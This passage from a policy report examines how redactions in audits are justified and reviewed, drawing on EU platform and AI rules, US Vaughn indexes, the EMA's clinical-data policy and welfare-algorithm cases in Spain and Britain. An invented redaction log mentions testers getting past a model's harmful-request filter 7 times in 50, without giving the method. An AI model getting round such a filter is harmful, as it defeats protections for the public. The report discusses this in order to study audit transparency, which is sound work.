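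The Commission was also concerned that early release could discourage platforms from including some information in their reports. The Ombudsman thought this unlikely, because platforms have a legal duty to supply the information and the Commission can fine them. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), dated May 7, closed the case with a finding of maladministration, but the passages remained redacted.

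No published decision appears to challenge a platform's redactions. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching other transparency duties, and the commitments it later accepted from X concern the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. Officials may have privately persuaded platforms to restore some redacted passages, but the public has no way of knowing.

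### The AI Act's code of practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does not require a yearly published audit of general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. Its strictest duties for such models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out how they can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

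Under that chapter, the developer writes a model report describing its risk assessment, safeguards and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model in the EU. It may redact this copy only where national security law requires it.

The public gets much less. The developer publishes a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

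| | Audit reports under the Digital Services Act | Model reports under the AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | An auditor hired by the platform | The developer |
| Who gets the full text | The Commission and the national coordinator | The AI Office |
| What the public gets | The report, minus what the platform removes | A summary, where necessary |
| Marking of removed text | Expected under the Commission's guidance | Not required |
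| Reasons for removals | Sent to the authorities | Not required |

Nearly everything a developer withholds from the public under the code is therefore omitted without any marking. The Digital Services Act is the better model here, because readers of even a badly redacted audit report can see that BDO's sample is missing, whereas a summary could mention a successful test without revealing that a sample existed.

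Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national regulators and others who apply the act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and investigations. It does not bind developers or list what they may remove from their own publications. Authorities must request only the data they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a later leak, but someone who questions a redaction years afterwards may find that the official copy is gone. California, by contrast, requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years.

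Under the timetable in the 2024 act, Article 78 and the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. As of December 2026, the AI Office can therefore demand and enforce access to evidence about the newest models, but it has no general duty to publish its view of a developer's omissions.

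### How much protection a sealed annex gives

A sealed annex gives the authority the confidential text automatically, whereas British MPs are having to ask for a confidential copy of METR's report on Anthropic. A company that knows officials hold both versions has a reason not to black out a passage merely because it is embarrassing, even if officials check only occasionally.

Critics can object that regulators lack the staff to read the reports they receive. The first audits ran to many hundreds of pages, and few people have the technical skills to understand reports on AI models. The Commission charges the largest platforms an annual supervisory fee, which can help pay for staff, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) accounts for the fees and costs of 2025. This funding does not guarantee that the Commission can hire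 people with the right skills.

Officials also do not need to check every redaction. If eight of a report's 40 redactions are unjustified, an official who checks ten at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the eight, which would be reason enough to examine the rest. Random checks therefore work well against a company that habitually removes too much, but an official using them would find a single crucial passage hidden among 39 legitimate redactions only 25% of the time. It would be better to begin with the redactions closest to the report's main conclusions, which requires the official to understand the argument as well as the secrecy rules.

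Leaks are a more serious objection for AI than for social media. In January 2026 the judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives posted what appears to be the full decision of the European Commission (2026) against X. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes that the document was framed as a "secret censorship ruling", although the act requires such decisions to be published. X also had a copy, so the posting does not show that the Commission's files were insecure, but it does show that a document can become public through a route the regulator does not control. That posting did little harm, but a leak of hazardous capability details could do lasting damage.

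The risk of a leak is a good reason to keep the most dangerous details out of the regulator's files. Officials could read those few passages on the developer's premises and record only their conclusions. But most of what companies redact on commercial grounds, such as an audit contract or the name of an internal policy, would cause limited harm if it leaked, so the risk is a weak reason to withhold the rest.

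The hardest problem is that the public can learn very little from a regulator's silence. In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a redaction had a 43% chance of covering an adverse passage, and a statement from a strict attester who had read every redaction lowered that chance to 7%. If an equally strict regulator instead read only a quarter of the redactions and published all its objections but nothing else, the chance would fall only to 37% for a redaction that drew no objection. If the regulator objected only in private and the company left the text redacted, the chance would stay at 43%.

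The Commission checks whether a redaction has a lawful ground, so its approval does not show readers whether the missing text is material, even if the Commission has read the full report.

The Commission could reduce both problems by publishing a short statement with each report, saying how many redactions its staff had read, how many passages the company had restored as a result, and whether the remaining redactions would change a reader's view of the conclusions. The Commission might object that any comment could prejudge an investigation. That could justify omitting the last item while an investigation is open, but the first two are only counts, and the public would learn from them whether staff had read the annex.

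## Item-by-item justification: the Vaughn index and the European Medicines Agency's redaction tables

Platforms give the European Commission their reasons for redacting an audit report, but readers of the report do not see those reasons. In American freedom-of-information cases, a government agency must explain each redaction to the person requesting the document. A court created this duty in 1973, in a dispute over documents that were in effect audit reports.

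### A secret that nobody could contest

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions, such as national security, personal privacy or confidential commercial information, and it has to prove that the exemption applies.

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, citing three exemptions. When Vaughn sued, the commission's only evidence about what the evaluations contained was an official's sworn opinion that they were exempt. The trial judge ruled for the government without giving reasons.

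On appeal, Judge Wilkey (1973) wrote in *Vaughn v. Rosen* that Vaughn had no way to dispute the claim that the evaluations contained personal information, because he had never seen them. A judge could read them in private (*in camera* inspection), but they probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and no opponent of secrecy would be there to point out the weak claims.

Wilkey also thought the procedure encouraged agencies to claim that too much was exempt. Releasing a document gained them little and might embarrass them. If an agency claimed that everything was exempt, the court had to sort the material. When there was enough of it, the agency could point to a few clearly exempt pages and persuade the court that the rest were similar.

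The appeals court sent the case back and told agencies that courts would no longer accept general assertions. An agency must divide a long document into manageable parts, specify which parts it considers exempt, and link each one to a reason. The explanation does not have to reveal the secret material. The two sides can then set aside the items they agree on, and the judge can rule on the others one at a time. In a very large case, the judge may appoint a special master to read the documents and assess the agency's claims.

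Lawyers call the resulting list a Vaughn index. A typical entry identifies a document, describes what the agency removed, and explains which exemption applies and why. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Justice* records an index of 139 documents in a case about surveillance devices.

An exemption covers only the exempt passage, so the agency must release all the other text that it can reasonably separate. In *Comptel v. FCC* (2012), a judge rejected an index partly because the agency had not shown that it had done this. According to the Department of Justice's *Vaughn Index*, a digest of rulings, the judge wanted a statement on separable text for each document. Anthropic's entry "Appendix redacted" would have been hard to defend under this rule.

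Sometimes an index entry would itself reveal the secret. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a journalist requested records of the CIA's efforts to stop the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny having such records. The appeals court required it to justify even that refusal in public, in as much detail as possible. Lawyers now call a refusal to confirm or deny a "Glomar response". It works only if the agency answers the same way whether or not the records exist. If a company denied nine rumours about its models and declined to comment on the tenth, readers would infer that the tenth was true.

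### Facebook's privacy assessments

Under a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook had to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy controls every two years for 20 years, and it hired the accounting firm PwC. As Fortune (2019) reported, the FTC published three of the assessments with dozens of pages blanked out, and in all three PwC concluded that the privacy programme was working. During the period they covered, a researcher's app collected data on as many as 87 million users, and the data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

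After the scandal broke in March 2018, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group whose complaints had led to the settlement, requested the full assessments and the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) correspondence about them, and sued a month later. The FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion* (2019) describes what followed. The FTC reviewed its redactions, released new versions in June 2018 and finished releasing the correspondence in October. EPIC then asked about roughly 50 pages of withheld material, and the FTC gave it a Vaughn index in February 2019. Facebook and PwC refused to authorise any further release, and Facebook joined the lawsuit to defend the redactions.

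No judge ruled on those pages. After reading the index, EPIC planned to argue that much of the material was not confidential under the existing legal test, which usually required a likelihood of substantial competitive harm. In June 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. EPIC then dropped its challenge. Its *Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment on Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2019) acknowledges that the challenge had depended on the old test.

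The narrower the grounds for withholding, the more an index helps the reader. It lets the reader check whether a passage fits a ground, but if the ground covers most of what a company keeps private, even an honest, detailed entry will usually justify the redaction.

The correspondence revealed more. In a letter of June 2015, quoted by EPIC, the FTC complained that PwC had excluded "any independently operated affiliates" and had not shown how Facebook handled the privacy effects of its acquisitions. The FTC raised similar concerns in 2017 and, by EPIC's account, accepted the written reassurances it received without further inquiry. Readers could now see that PwC's favourable conclusion had a narrower basis than it seemed, although the disputed pages were still withheld.

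Facebook's later assessments were less favourable but still redacted. In one 230-page assessment, the assessor reported "substantial" shortfalls in the company's privacy programme. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the full explanation of those shortfalls was redacted.

### The Siemens monitor's reports

In another case, a judge did read some of the hidden text. Siemens, the German engineering company, pleaded guilty in 2008 to violating an American anti-bribery law and had to hire an independent monitor. It chose Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, who made more than 150 recommendations over four years and certified each year that Siemens was complying with the plea agreement.

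100Reporters, a non-profit news organisation, requested Waigel's reports in 2013 and sued the Department of Justice in 2014. The department released about 500 pages, many of them redacted, and withheld 4,293 in full, according to *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018). Siemens and Waigel joined the case to oppose disclosure. Waigel had promised Siemens confidentiality and, according to Courthouse News, argued that future monitors would lose access to companies if the reports were released.

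Judge Rudolph Contreras found the department's index inadequate in 2017. He could not tell from it whether the department had released everything it could separate from the exempt material, or whether some of the documents had been part of a government decision, which was one of the department's grounds for withholding them. He ordered the department to give him one of Waigel's annual work plans and one annual report, with their attachments, to read in private.

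The index had described a work plan as containing Siemens's staff numbers, new orders and business strategy in each country. Contreras found such information in the plan he read, but almost all of it was in one of the eight sections. Most of the rest described how Waigel worked. For example, the department had blacked out that his team had reviewed about 10,000 company documents and observed more than twenty meetings. Contreras let the department withhold only the section on countries as commercial information. The sample sizes missing from BDO's audit of X are the same kind of detail as those document and meeting counts.

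Contreras agreed, however, that most of the annual report described Siemens's business and compliance programmes, and ordered the release only of passages such as general summaries of good practice in the industry. He also accepted that the annual reports could be withheld because the government had used them in its yearly decisions about Siemens. According to the Department of Justice's *100Reporters LLC v. DOJ*, he thought publication was likely to discourage companies from supplying such information. This concern has some merit, though Siemens's plea agreement required it to cooperate.

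Because the sample contained so many unjustified redactions, Contreras ordered the department to re-examine the rest of the documents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), the law firm that represented 100Reporters, presented the ruling as an important win for public access. The Associated Press' *Slammed for bribery, Siemens continued to ignore red flags* reported that heavy redactions still covered much of the material.

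An investigation published by the McGraw Center and based on the documents found that all 114 recommendations in Waigel's first report were still blacked out. A former Siemens compliance officer in China disclosed one of them, which was that the company should review its checks on business partners, particularly resellers. The investigation also found a 2010 memo exempting many Chinese intermediaries from those checks. A reader trying to judge whether Siemens had reformed would have wanted both the recommendation and the memo. The judge's private reading recovered a good deal about the monitor's methods, but the recommendation came from a former employee.

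In 2021 a New York court also ordered private inspection of a monitor's report on Volkswagen, after rejecting the arguments for withholding it, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Feb. 3, 2021* (2021). But FOIA covers only records that a federal agency holds, so nobody can use it to request the full text of an AI audit if only the evaluator and the company have it.

### Policy 0070

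American agencies usually produce an index after refusing a request, and often after someone has sued. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, requires the justification before publication. Since October 2016, it has published clinical reports under its Policy 0070. Drug companies submit these reports when they apply to sell a medicine.

The company first sends the EMA a copy with its proposed redactions marked, and a table justifying each piece of information it wants to withhold as commercially confidential. The EMA accepts or rejects each proposal. The company then has seven days to agree in writing, according to LexBlog, and submits a final version for publication. The EMA's *Clinical data publication* describes two kinds of marking: a black box with a red label for commercial information, and a light blue box with a black label for personal data. Readers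 can see the ground for every redaction, but not the company's argument for it.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) presumes that clinical data are not commercially confidential. A company that disagrees has to show that the information is not already public and that disclosing it may undermine the company's legitimate economic interests. The EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives the results for the first year, when the agency published the reports on 50 medicines.

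| Commercial redactions, first year | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by companies | 454 | 100% |
| Rejected by the EMA | 345 | 76% |
| Accepted by the EMA | 109 | 24% |
| Pages redacted, out of 1,308,244 | 134 | 0.01% |

The EMA could reject a proposed redaction for several reasons at once. It found the justification insufficient in 216 cases and the information already public in 172, which suggests that many companies had not checked what was public. Most of the redactions it accepted covered specific information, such as the exact composition of a product or the details of a laboratory method.

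This doesn't show that three-quarters of an AI company's redactions are needless, because the drug companies were new to the process and risked little by asking for too much. Still, METR differed greatly from the EMA in accepting nearly all of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic may have redacted more carefully than the drug companies, but the EMA could also refuse a redaction without worrying about losing future access to the company.

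The 0.01% figure leaves out personal data, which the companies redacted much more heavily. In 27 of the 54 applications they removed every case narrative, the account of what happened to an individual patient. A researcher looking for a side effect that the company had misjudged would want to read these, and the EMA acknowledges that removing them makes the reports less useful. The EMA was strict about trade secrecy, but it let each company choose its own method of protecting patients, provided the company published a report on how the method affected the usefulness of the data. In 11 applications the company did not document its approach.

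The EMA has also struggled to keep up with the work. It missed its target of publishing within 60 days of a decision, cut back publication in 2018 as it prepared to leave London because of Brexit, and later suspended it for everything except Covid-19 medicines. It resumed with new active substances that had received an opinion from September 2023 onwards. Since April 2025, the policy has again covered a wider range of applications, including those that fail or that companies withdraw, and major changes such as new uses for an existing medicine (Kirkegaard, 2025). It excludes generics, hybrids and biosimilars, which are versions or close relatives of existing medicines (Quigley, 2024, *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit*).

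Strict review of redactions also gives companies a reason to leave confidential information out of their reports from the start. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised this as the safest course. Drug companies can leave out only so much, because the EMA needs the evidence to approve the medicine. California's law gives AI developers more room to do this.

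### A redaction log for an AI audit

Suppose an auditor concludes that an AI company's safeguards against misuse are adequate, and the published report comes with the following log. The company and the audit are invented.

| Entry | Place and length | What is missing | Ground | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page 9, one figure | Cost of the largest training run | Trade secrecy: rivals could work out how efficient the method is | None |
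| 2 | Page 17, 11 lines | Two test questions about growing a pathogen, with the model's answers; the overall score is visible | Public safety: the answers would help people without access to the model | None |
| 3 | Page 23, 18 lines | Confidential information about safeguards | Business and security reasons | Not stated |
| 4 | Page 38, six names | Staff whom the auditor interviewed; their job titles are visible | Privacy: they could face retaliation | None |

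Entry 3 is too vague and combines two grounds without indicating which lines each applies to. To rewrite it, the auditor has to check what each part of the 18 lines contains.

| Entry | Place and length | What is missing | Ground | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Page 23, lines 1–10 | How testers got past the filter that blocks harmful requests | Security: the method still works | The auditor's conclusion assumes that the company will fix this |
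| 3b | Page 23, lines 11–13 | Name of the filter's supplier | Trade secrecy: rivals do not know which supplier the company uses | None |

Lines 14 to 18 are no longer in the log because the auditor restored them. They contained the testers' success rate, 7 out of 50 attempts, which neither ground for redaction covered. A reader now knows that the attack works about one time in seven and that the company has not fixed it, which makes the word "adequate" less reassuring.

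An attacker who reads this entry learns that someone has beaten the filter, but not how. The auditor left out the type of request involved and the date of the planned repair because an attacker could have used them to work out where to look and how much time was left. If even the method's existence were too sensitive to mention, the entry could refer to "an unresolved weakness in the safeguards" and keep the last column unchanged. That column is the most useful one for readers and gives attackers very little help. A Vaughn index has no such column, because American courts ask whether a passage fits an exemption, not whether it would change a reader's mind.

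### Boilerplate, cost and delay

People who have to justify hundreds of redactions tend to reuse the same sentences, and a court can reject this boilerplate only if somebody sues. In the Siemens case, the Department of Justice argued that naming the company's executives could lead to "comment and speculation" and expose them to harassment. Contreras rejected this because the department had no facts to support it and the names were already public. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit, the court that decided *Vaughn*, found that the FBI had not explained its withholding in enough detail.

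A specific entry can also mislead. The department's description of the work plans was detailed and partly accurate, but nothing in it indicated that most of the plan Contreras read was about something else, which he discovered only by reading it.

Litigation is slow and expensive. 100Reporters waited almost five years from its request to the 2018 ruling. EPIC waited ten months from filing suit to receiving the index, and Mealey's (2020) reports that a magistrate judge then recommended against making the FTC pay EPIC's legal fees. The EMA's system is faster but still takes a lot of work. In the first year, 14 of the 54 applications failed the initial check and 19 final versions were unfit to publish. One published version had redactions that readers could see through, and the EMA took it down after a member of the public noticed.

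Agencies and courts have tried several ways to reduce the burden. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* describes coded indexes, in which the agency explains each category of redaction once and marks each redaction with its category's code. This works well for nearly identical redactions, such as phone numbers, but more varied ones end up with boilerplate explanations again. Contreras's approach of reading a sample, and ordering a full review if it contains too many errors, preserves more of the incentive to be accurate. The EMA offered companies individual advice on their first submission, and those that accepted were twice as likely to pass the initial check.

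Wilkey suggested writing documents so that the secret parts are easy to remove, which would take less work. Federal investigators had already begun doing this after a law required them to give defence lawyers some of their records. An AI auditor could likewise put test scores in the main text and the details of successful attacks in an annex, so that the details could be removed without losing the scores.

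The effort of compiling logs is a weak objection to using them in AI audits. The *Vaughn* court was dealing with agencies that might withhold thousands of pages, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report had five redacted passages. METR's table of redacted evidence already provided part of what a log would, but METR could not appeal to anyone with the power to order the release of a disputed passage. Courts can order release when they have jurisdiction, and some information commissioners and inspectors general can review a refusal without a lawsuit.

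## Independent review of refusals: welfare algorithms in Spain and Britain, and US inspectors general

In many countries, people can ask an information commissioner to review a public body's refusal to release a document, without filing a lawsuit. Courts or tribunals can then review the commissioner's decision. Requests for information about welfare algorithms went through both stages in Spain and Britain, and the reviewers did not always agree.

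### BOSCO

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. A household applies to its electricity company, which enters the applicant's details into a government program called BOSCO. The program checks whether the applicant meets the legal conditions and shows a green or red flag, which the company must follow. BOSCO gives no reasons for a red flag.

In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom that monitors public institutions, asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply, which Spanish law treats as a refusal, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, Spain's information commissioner.

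The council ruled in February 2019 that the ministry had to release everything except the code. It rejected the ministry's claims about national and public security because the ministry had barely argued for them, but it accepted that the code was the state's intellectual property. The ministry then handed over a description of how BOSCO worked and a set of test cases listing types of applicant and how the program should respond to each.

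According to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were preventing eligible people from getting the discount. In court, Civio cited widows the program had turned down and large families it had asked for a form of consent that the rules did not require. Civio wanted the code so it could look for other errors.

Civio sued and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. Both courts relied on a report by the head of the technical unit that ran BOSCO. He warned that an attacker could study the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach connected databases. Those databases held tax records and showed who was disabled or a victim of gender violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) points out that the report also mentioned attackers using the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.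 The unit head knew the system well, but he was also defending the security of a program his own unit managed.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

Spain's Supreme Court overruled both lower courts and the council on September 11, 2025, and ordered the government to give Civio the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

On intellectual property, Civio had argued that BOSCO was a translation of the subsidy rules into computer language, and that laws and their official translations have no copyright. The court disagreed, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright covered the program. But Spanish law allows a public body to withhold information only if this is justified and proportionate in the particular case, so the court still had to weigh the copyright against the public interest. The judges thought copyright's purpose of letting creators earn a return on their work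 mattered much less when the state had written the program itself, under a legal duty, to serve the public. They added that the government could limit unauthorised copying by making Civio sign a confidentiality agreement or forbidding it to pass on the code.

The security argument was harder for Civio to rebut because the Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried a risk. It could still decide whether the risk justified secrecy, which the lower courts had not considered. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that revealing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. The court reasoned that if a risk common to all programs justified secrecy, the public would never have a right to see source code. It also noted that the code contained no personal data, that outside experts might find flaws and help fix them, and that the government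 had published the code of its own Covid contact-tracing app.

These are good answers to a general warning. The court was less convincing when it said any risk would be confined to a narrow program, because the ministry's expert had warned that attackers could move from BOSCO into other databases. The judges thought the government had not described the risks specifically enough. Evidence of a particular flaw that could not be fixed quickly might have changed the result, or at least delayed the code's release.

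The court also rejected the argument that the documents Civio already had were enough. A functional description sets out what a program should do, so it may not reveal an error in the code. The same problem arises when an AI company publicly describes a safeguard but withholds the evidence of how it performs.

One reason the judges gave for public access was that no independent authority supervised programs like BOSCO. This suggests the case for publishing the full text is weaker where a capable regulator already checks it.

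### After the ruling

Civio (2025) called the judgment a giant step towards transparency in algorithms, but wrote in its management report for 2025 that it was still waiting for the code at the end of the year. It had also counted 324 cases in which the central government had not complied with transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 involving regional and local bodies.

Other authorities still use similar arguments. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) describes a dispute over an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers in Galicia, a region in north-west Spain. The regional government and the region's transparency commission oppose releasing the model. They argue that publication would cost the government its return on investment, and cite unspecified security problems. Civio has appealed to Galicia's high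 court. The Supreme Court's reasoning should help Civio, but a trained AI model differs from a program that applies written rules, and the Galician court may weigh the interests differently.

### Britain's fraud-detection assessments

In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a privacy campaigner, asked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for its data protection impact assessments of AI and profiling in its counter-fraud service. These assessments set out how a project will use personal data, the risks to the people concerned, and how the organisation will reduce them. The DWP refused, arguing that the details would help people commit fraud.

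Hurfurt complained to the Information Commissioner, whose office (the ICO) enforces Britain's freedom-of-information law. A caseworker visited the DWP, read the withheld text and discussed principles for redacting it. The DWP then released redacted versions of the five assessments in February 2023, ten months after the request. In March the Commissioner decided the DWP could withhold the rest.

Hurfurt appealed. The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the reviewers examined the redactions. A judge and two other members read the assessments in full and questioned DWP witnesses, partly in a closed session that Hurfurt could not attend. He received a summary of that session, and the tribunal made sure that someone had asked about every subject he had raised.

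During the closed session, the Commissioner's lawyer, who had read the redacted text, questioned a DWP witness about redactions in the sections on risk. The witness agreed that risks to the department's systems differed from risks to people's rights. The next morning, the DWP responded by offering to release its risk scores and more of the text on data protection. The Commissioner had accepted those redactions 14 months earlier.

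The tribunal dismissed the rest of the appeal on March 3, 2026, almost four years after the request. The judge apologised for the 21 months Hurfurt had waited since the hearing, citing ill health and other duties.

The DWP offered fairly little evidence of harm. It gave the tribunal press reports of two large frauds, but neither report suggested that the criminals had used information about the DWP's systems. One group had used stolen identities, and the other had used fake documents and kept reapplying until its claims succeeded. The First-tier Tribunal did not give the department's opinion significant weight, but still found that criminals could use the withheld details to choose their targets or make phishing messages more convincing. It also accepted that harmless details could become useful in combination. This was harder to judge because the DWP kept no register of what it had already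 released.

The tribunal also criticised the documents because much of their content did not belong in a data protection assessment, and because the DWP had mixed risks to people with risks to its systems. The tribunal thought that separating the two kinds of risk would leave meaningless fragments. The DWP could have released more if it had kept them apart when writing the assessments.

Hurfurt lost, but the tribunal stated that most of the missing text did not concern automated decisions, AI, bias or protected characteristics such as race and disability. This is a redaction attestation from people who had read everything and had no stake in the programme. But the rest of the missing text may concern those subjects, and the tribunal gave part of its reasoning in a separate closed decision.

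The tribunal could not attach conditions to a release, because British law treats disclosure to one requester as disclosure to the world. A Spanish-style confidentiality agreement would have let Hurfurt read the text without making it public. He could then have reported his conclusions but perhaps not the text behind them, so readers would have had to trust him much as they trust METR.

### What the fairness analyses revealed

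An impact assessment describes risks a system might create, but someone has to measure a fraud model's results to find out whether it treats groups differently.

Another requester asked the DWP about its machine-learning models for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The department released some information and withheld the rest. The ICO's decision notice, *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), upheld the withholding on July 3 but found that the DWP had released some information too late.

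The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained an 11-page internal fairness analysis under the same law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a model that vets Universal Credit claims. The DWP still concluded there were "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

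Readers could not easily test that conclusion. According to Tech Monitor, the DWP redacted findings on how age, disability and nationality affected the system, saying that fraudsters could use them to manipulate it. The argument has some force, because a gang with many stolen identities might choose those from groups that the model rarely flags. But a statistically significant difference can be tiny or very large, so readers need at least a rough idea of its size to judge whether the treatment is fair. The DWP could perhaps have published broad ranges, which would be much less useful to a gang than exact figures.

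In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment of its model for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* calls human review the ultimate safeguard, because an employee decides whether to approve any request the model marks as high risk. This protects people from an automatic refusal but doesn't remove a disparity in who faces the extra check. However, the department says it also analyses whether the model delays payments to legitimate applicants.

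Some reviewers have learned more than the public through private discussions. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, discussed the details of the fairness assessment with the DWP and also drew on work by the National Audit Office and the ICO (IMA, 2026). Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes newly released operational details, with heavy redactions on how the department collects, processes and shares data. The Public Law Project told a parliamentary committee that the DWP had "rarely been proactive" in publishing information about these models.

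### Inspectors general and the classification appeals panel

In the United States, inspectors general audit and investigate federal agencies from within. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them broad access to their agency's records and lets them report problems to Congress. They can criticise an agency for keeping too much secret, but they cannot order it to release anything. Officials review an inspector general's own reports for classified information before publication.

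That review can change what readers understand. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general published a report on the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Johnson, who had reviewed the classified version, complained that four redacted footnotes contradicted parts of the public text. In April 2020 officials declassified much of the redacted material, which showed that the FBI had been warned that some of the reporting it used might contain Russian disinformation. The inspector general had included this information in the full report but lacked the power to publish it.

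The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel has more power over secrecy. President Clinton established it by executive order in 1995, and President Obama's 2009 order kept it. Its members are senior officials from State, Defense, Justice, the National Archives and other agencies. Someone who asks an agency to declassify a document and loses an appeal within the agency can take the case to the panel, which examines the classified text and decides by majority vote. An agency head who disagrees can appeal to the president.

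Between 1996 and the mid-2010s, the panel declassified well over half of the documents it ruled on, in whole or in part. A plausible explanation is that officials from other departments understand the risks but have less reason to protect the agency from embarrassment. General hostility to secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because the members' own institutions keep many secrets. A similar panel for AI audits would need people who understand training methods but work for neither the company nor its competitors.

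### How the reviewers compare

| Reviewer | Access to the withheld text | Source of technical knowledge | Power to release | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's transparency council, on BOSCO | Worked from the ministry's arguments | Ministry's technical unit | Can order release | Under three months |
| Spain's Supreme Court, on BOSCO | Worked from the case file and expert reports | Official experts | Can order release | Seven years after the request |
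| Britain's Information Commissioner, on Hurfurt's request | Caseworker read it at the DWP | DWP staff and the caseworker | Can order release | 11 months after the request |
| Britain's First-tier Tribunal, on Hurfurt's appeal | Read it in full | DWP witnesses | Can order release | Almost four years after the request |
| US inspectors general | Broad access | Their own auditors and investigators | Can only recommend | Varies |
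| US classification appeals panel | Examines the classified text | Officials from several agencies | Can declassify, subject to the president | Often years |

The British tribunal read every page and upheld most of the remaining redactions, while Spain's Supreme Court considered general arguments about the program and ordered all of it released. Access to the full text therefore did not by itself lead to more disclosure. The tribunal's decision is better evidence about whether the particular text should be withheld, because its members had read it.

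Most of these reviewers also depended on the body withholding the information for technical knowledge. The tribunal partly compensated by asking whether the DWP's examples supported its claims. A reviewer of AI audits would have to consider harder questions, such as whether disclosing a training statistic would save a competitor months of work, and would probably need its own experts.

Delay would be a serious problem in AI. If a tribunal took four years to rule on a redaction, the company would probably have replaced the model by then, and the missing text might be only of historical interest. The council decided on BOSCO in less than three months, but the Supreme Court found that it was wrong about the code.

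### What reversal rates can show

The classification panel reviews only documents that somebody requested and whose refusal they then appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when a refusal looks weak. The panel's record therefore doesn't show that agencies wrongly classify more than half of all their secrets.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them without justification. Requesters can often tell which refusals are weak, so they appeal half of the unjustified ones and 5% of the justified ones. A reviewer who makes no mistakes will reverse 50 of the 95 appealed refusals, or 53%, although only 10% of all refusals were unjustified.

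A second agency also makes 1,000 refusals, of which 400 are unjustified. Its explanations are so vague that requesters cannot tell which refusals are unjustified, and they appeal 5% of the justified and 5% of the unjustified ones. The same reviewer reverses 20 of the 50 appealed refusals, or 40%. The second agency's refusals are four times as likely to be unjustified as the first's, but its reversal rate is lower.

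The result also depends on what counts as a reversal. Hurfurt's appeal would count as a loss, even though the DWP released more text during the hearing. BOSCO could count as one successful challenge, or as one reversal in four decisions, because three bodies accepted the refusal to release the code before the Supreme Court overturned it. The classification panel's figures include documents that it released only in part. Many of those documents were also old, so agencies may have been right to classify some of them originally. Separate rules for automatic declassification release some old records without an appeal.

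A high reversal rate shows that agencies' refusals are unreliable in contested cases and that outside review is worthwhile. To estimate how often an agency is wrong overall, the reviewer would have to examine a random sample of all its refusals, including those nobody appealed. The European Medicines Agency's 76% rejection rate does not have this problem, because the agency reviewed every commercial redaction, not only the contested ones.

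## Excessive confidentiality claims at the EPA and the SEC

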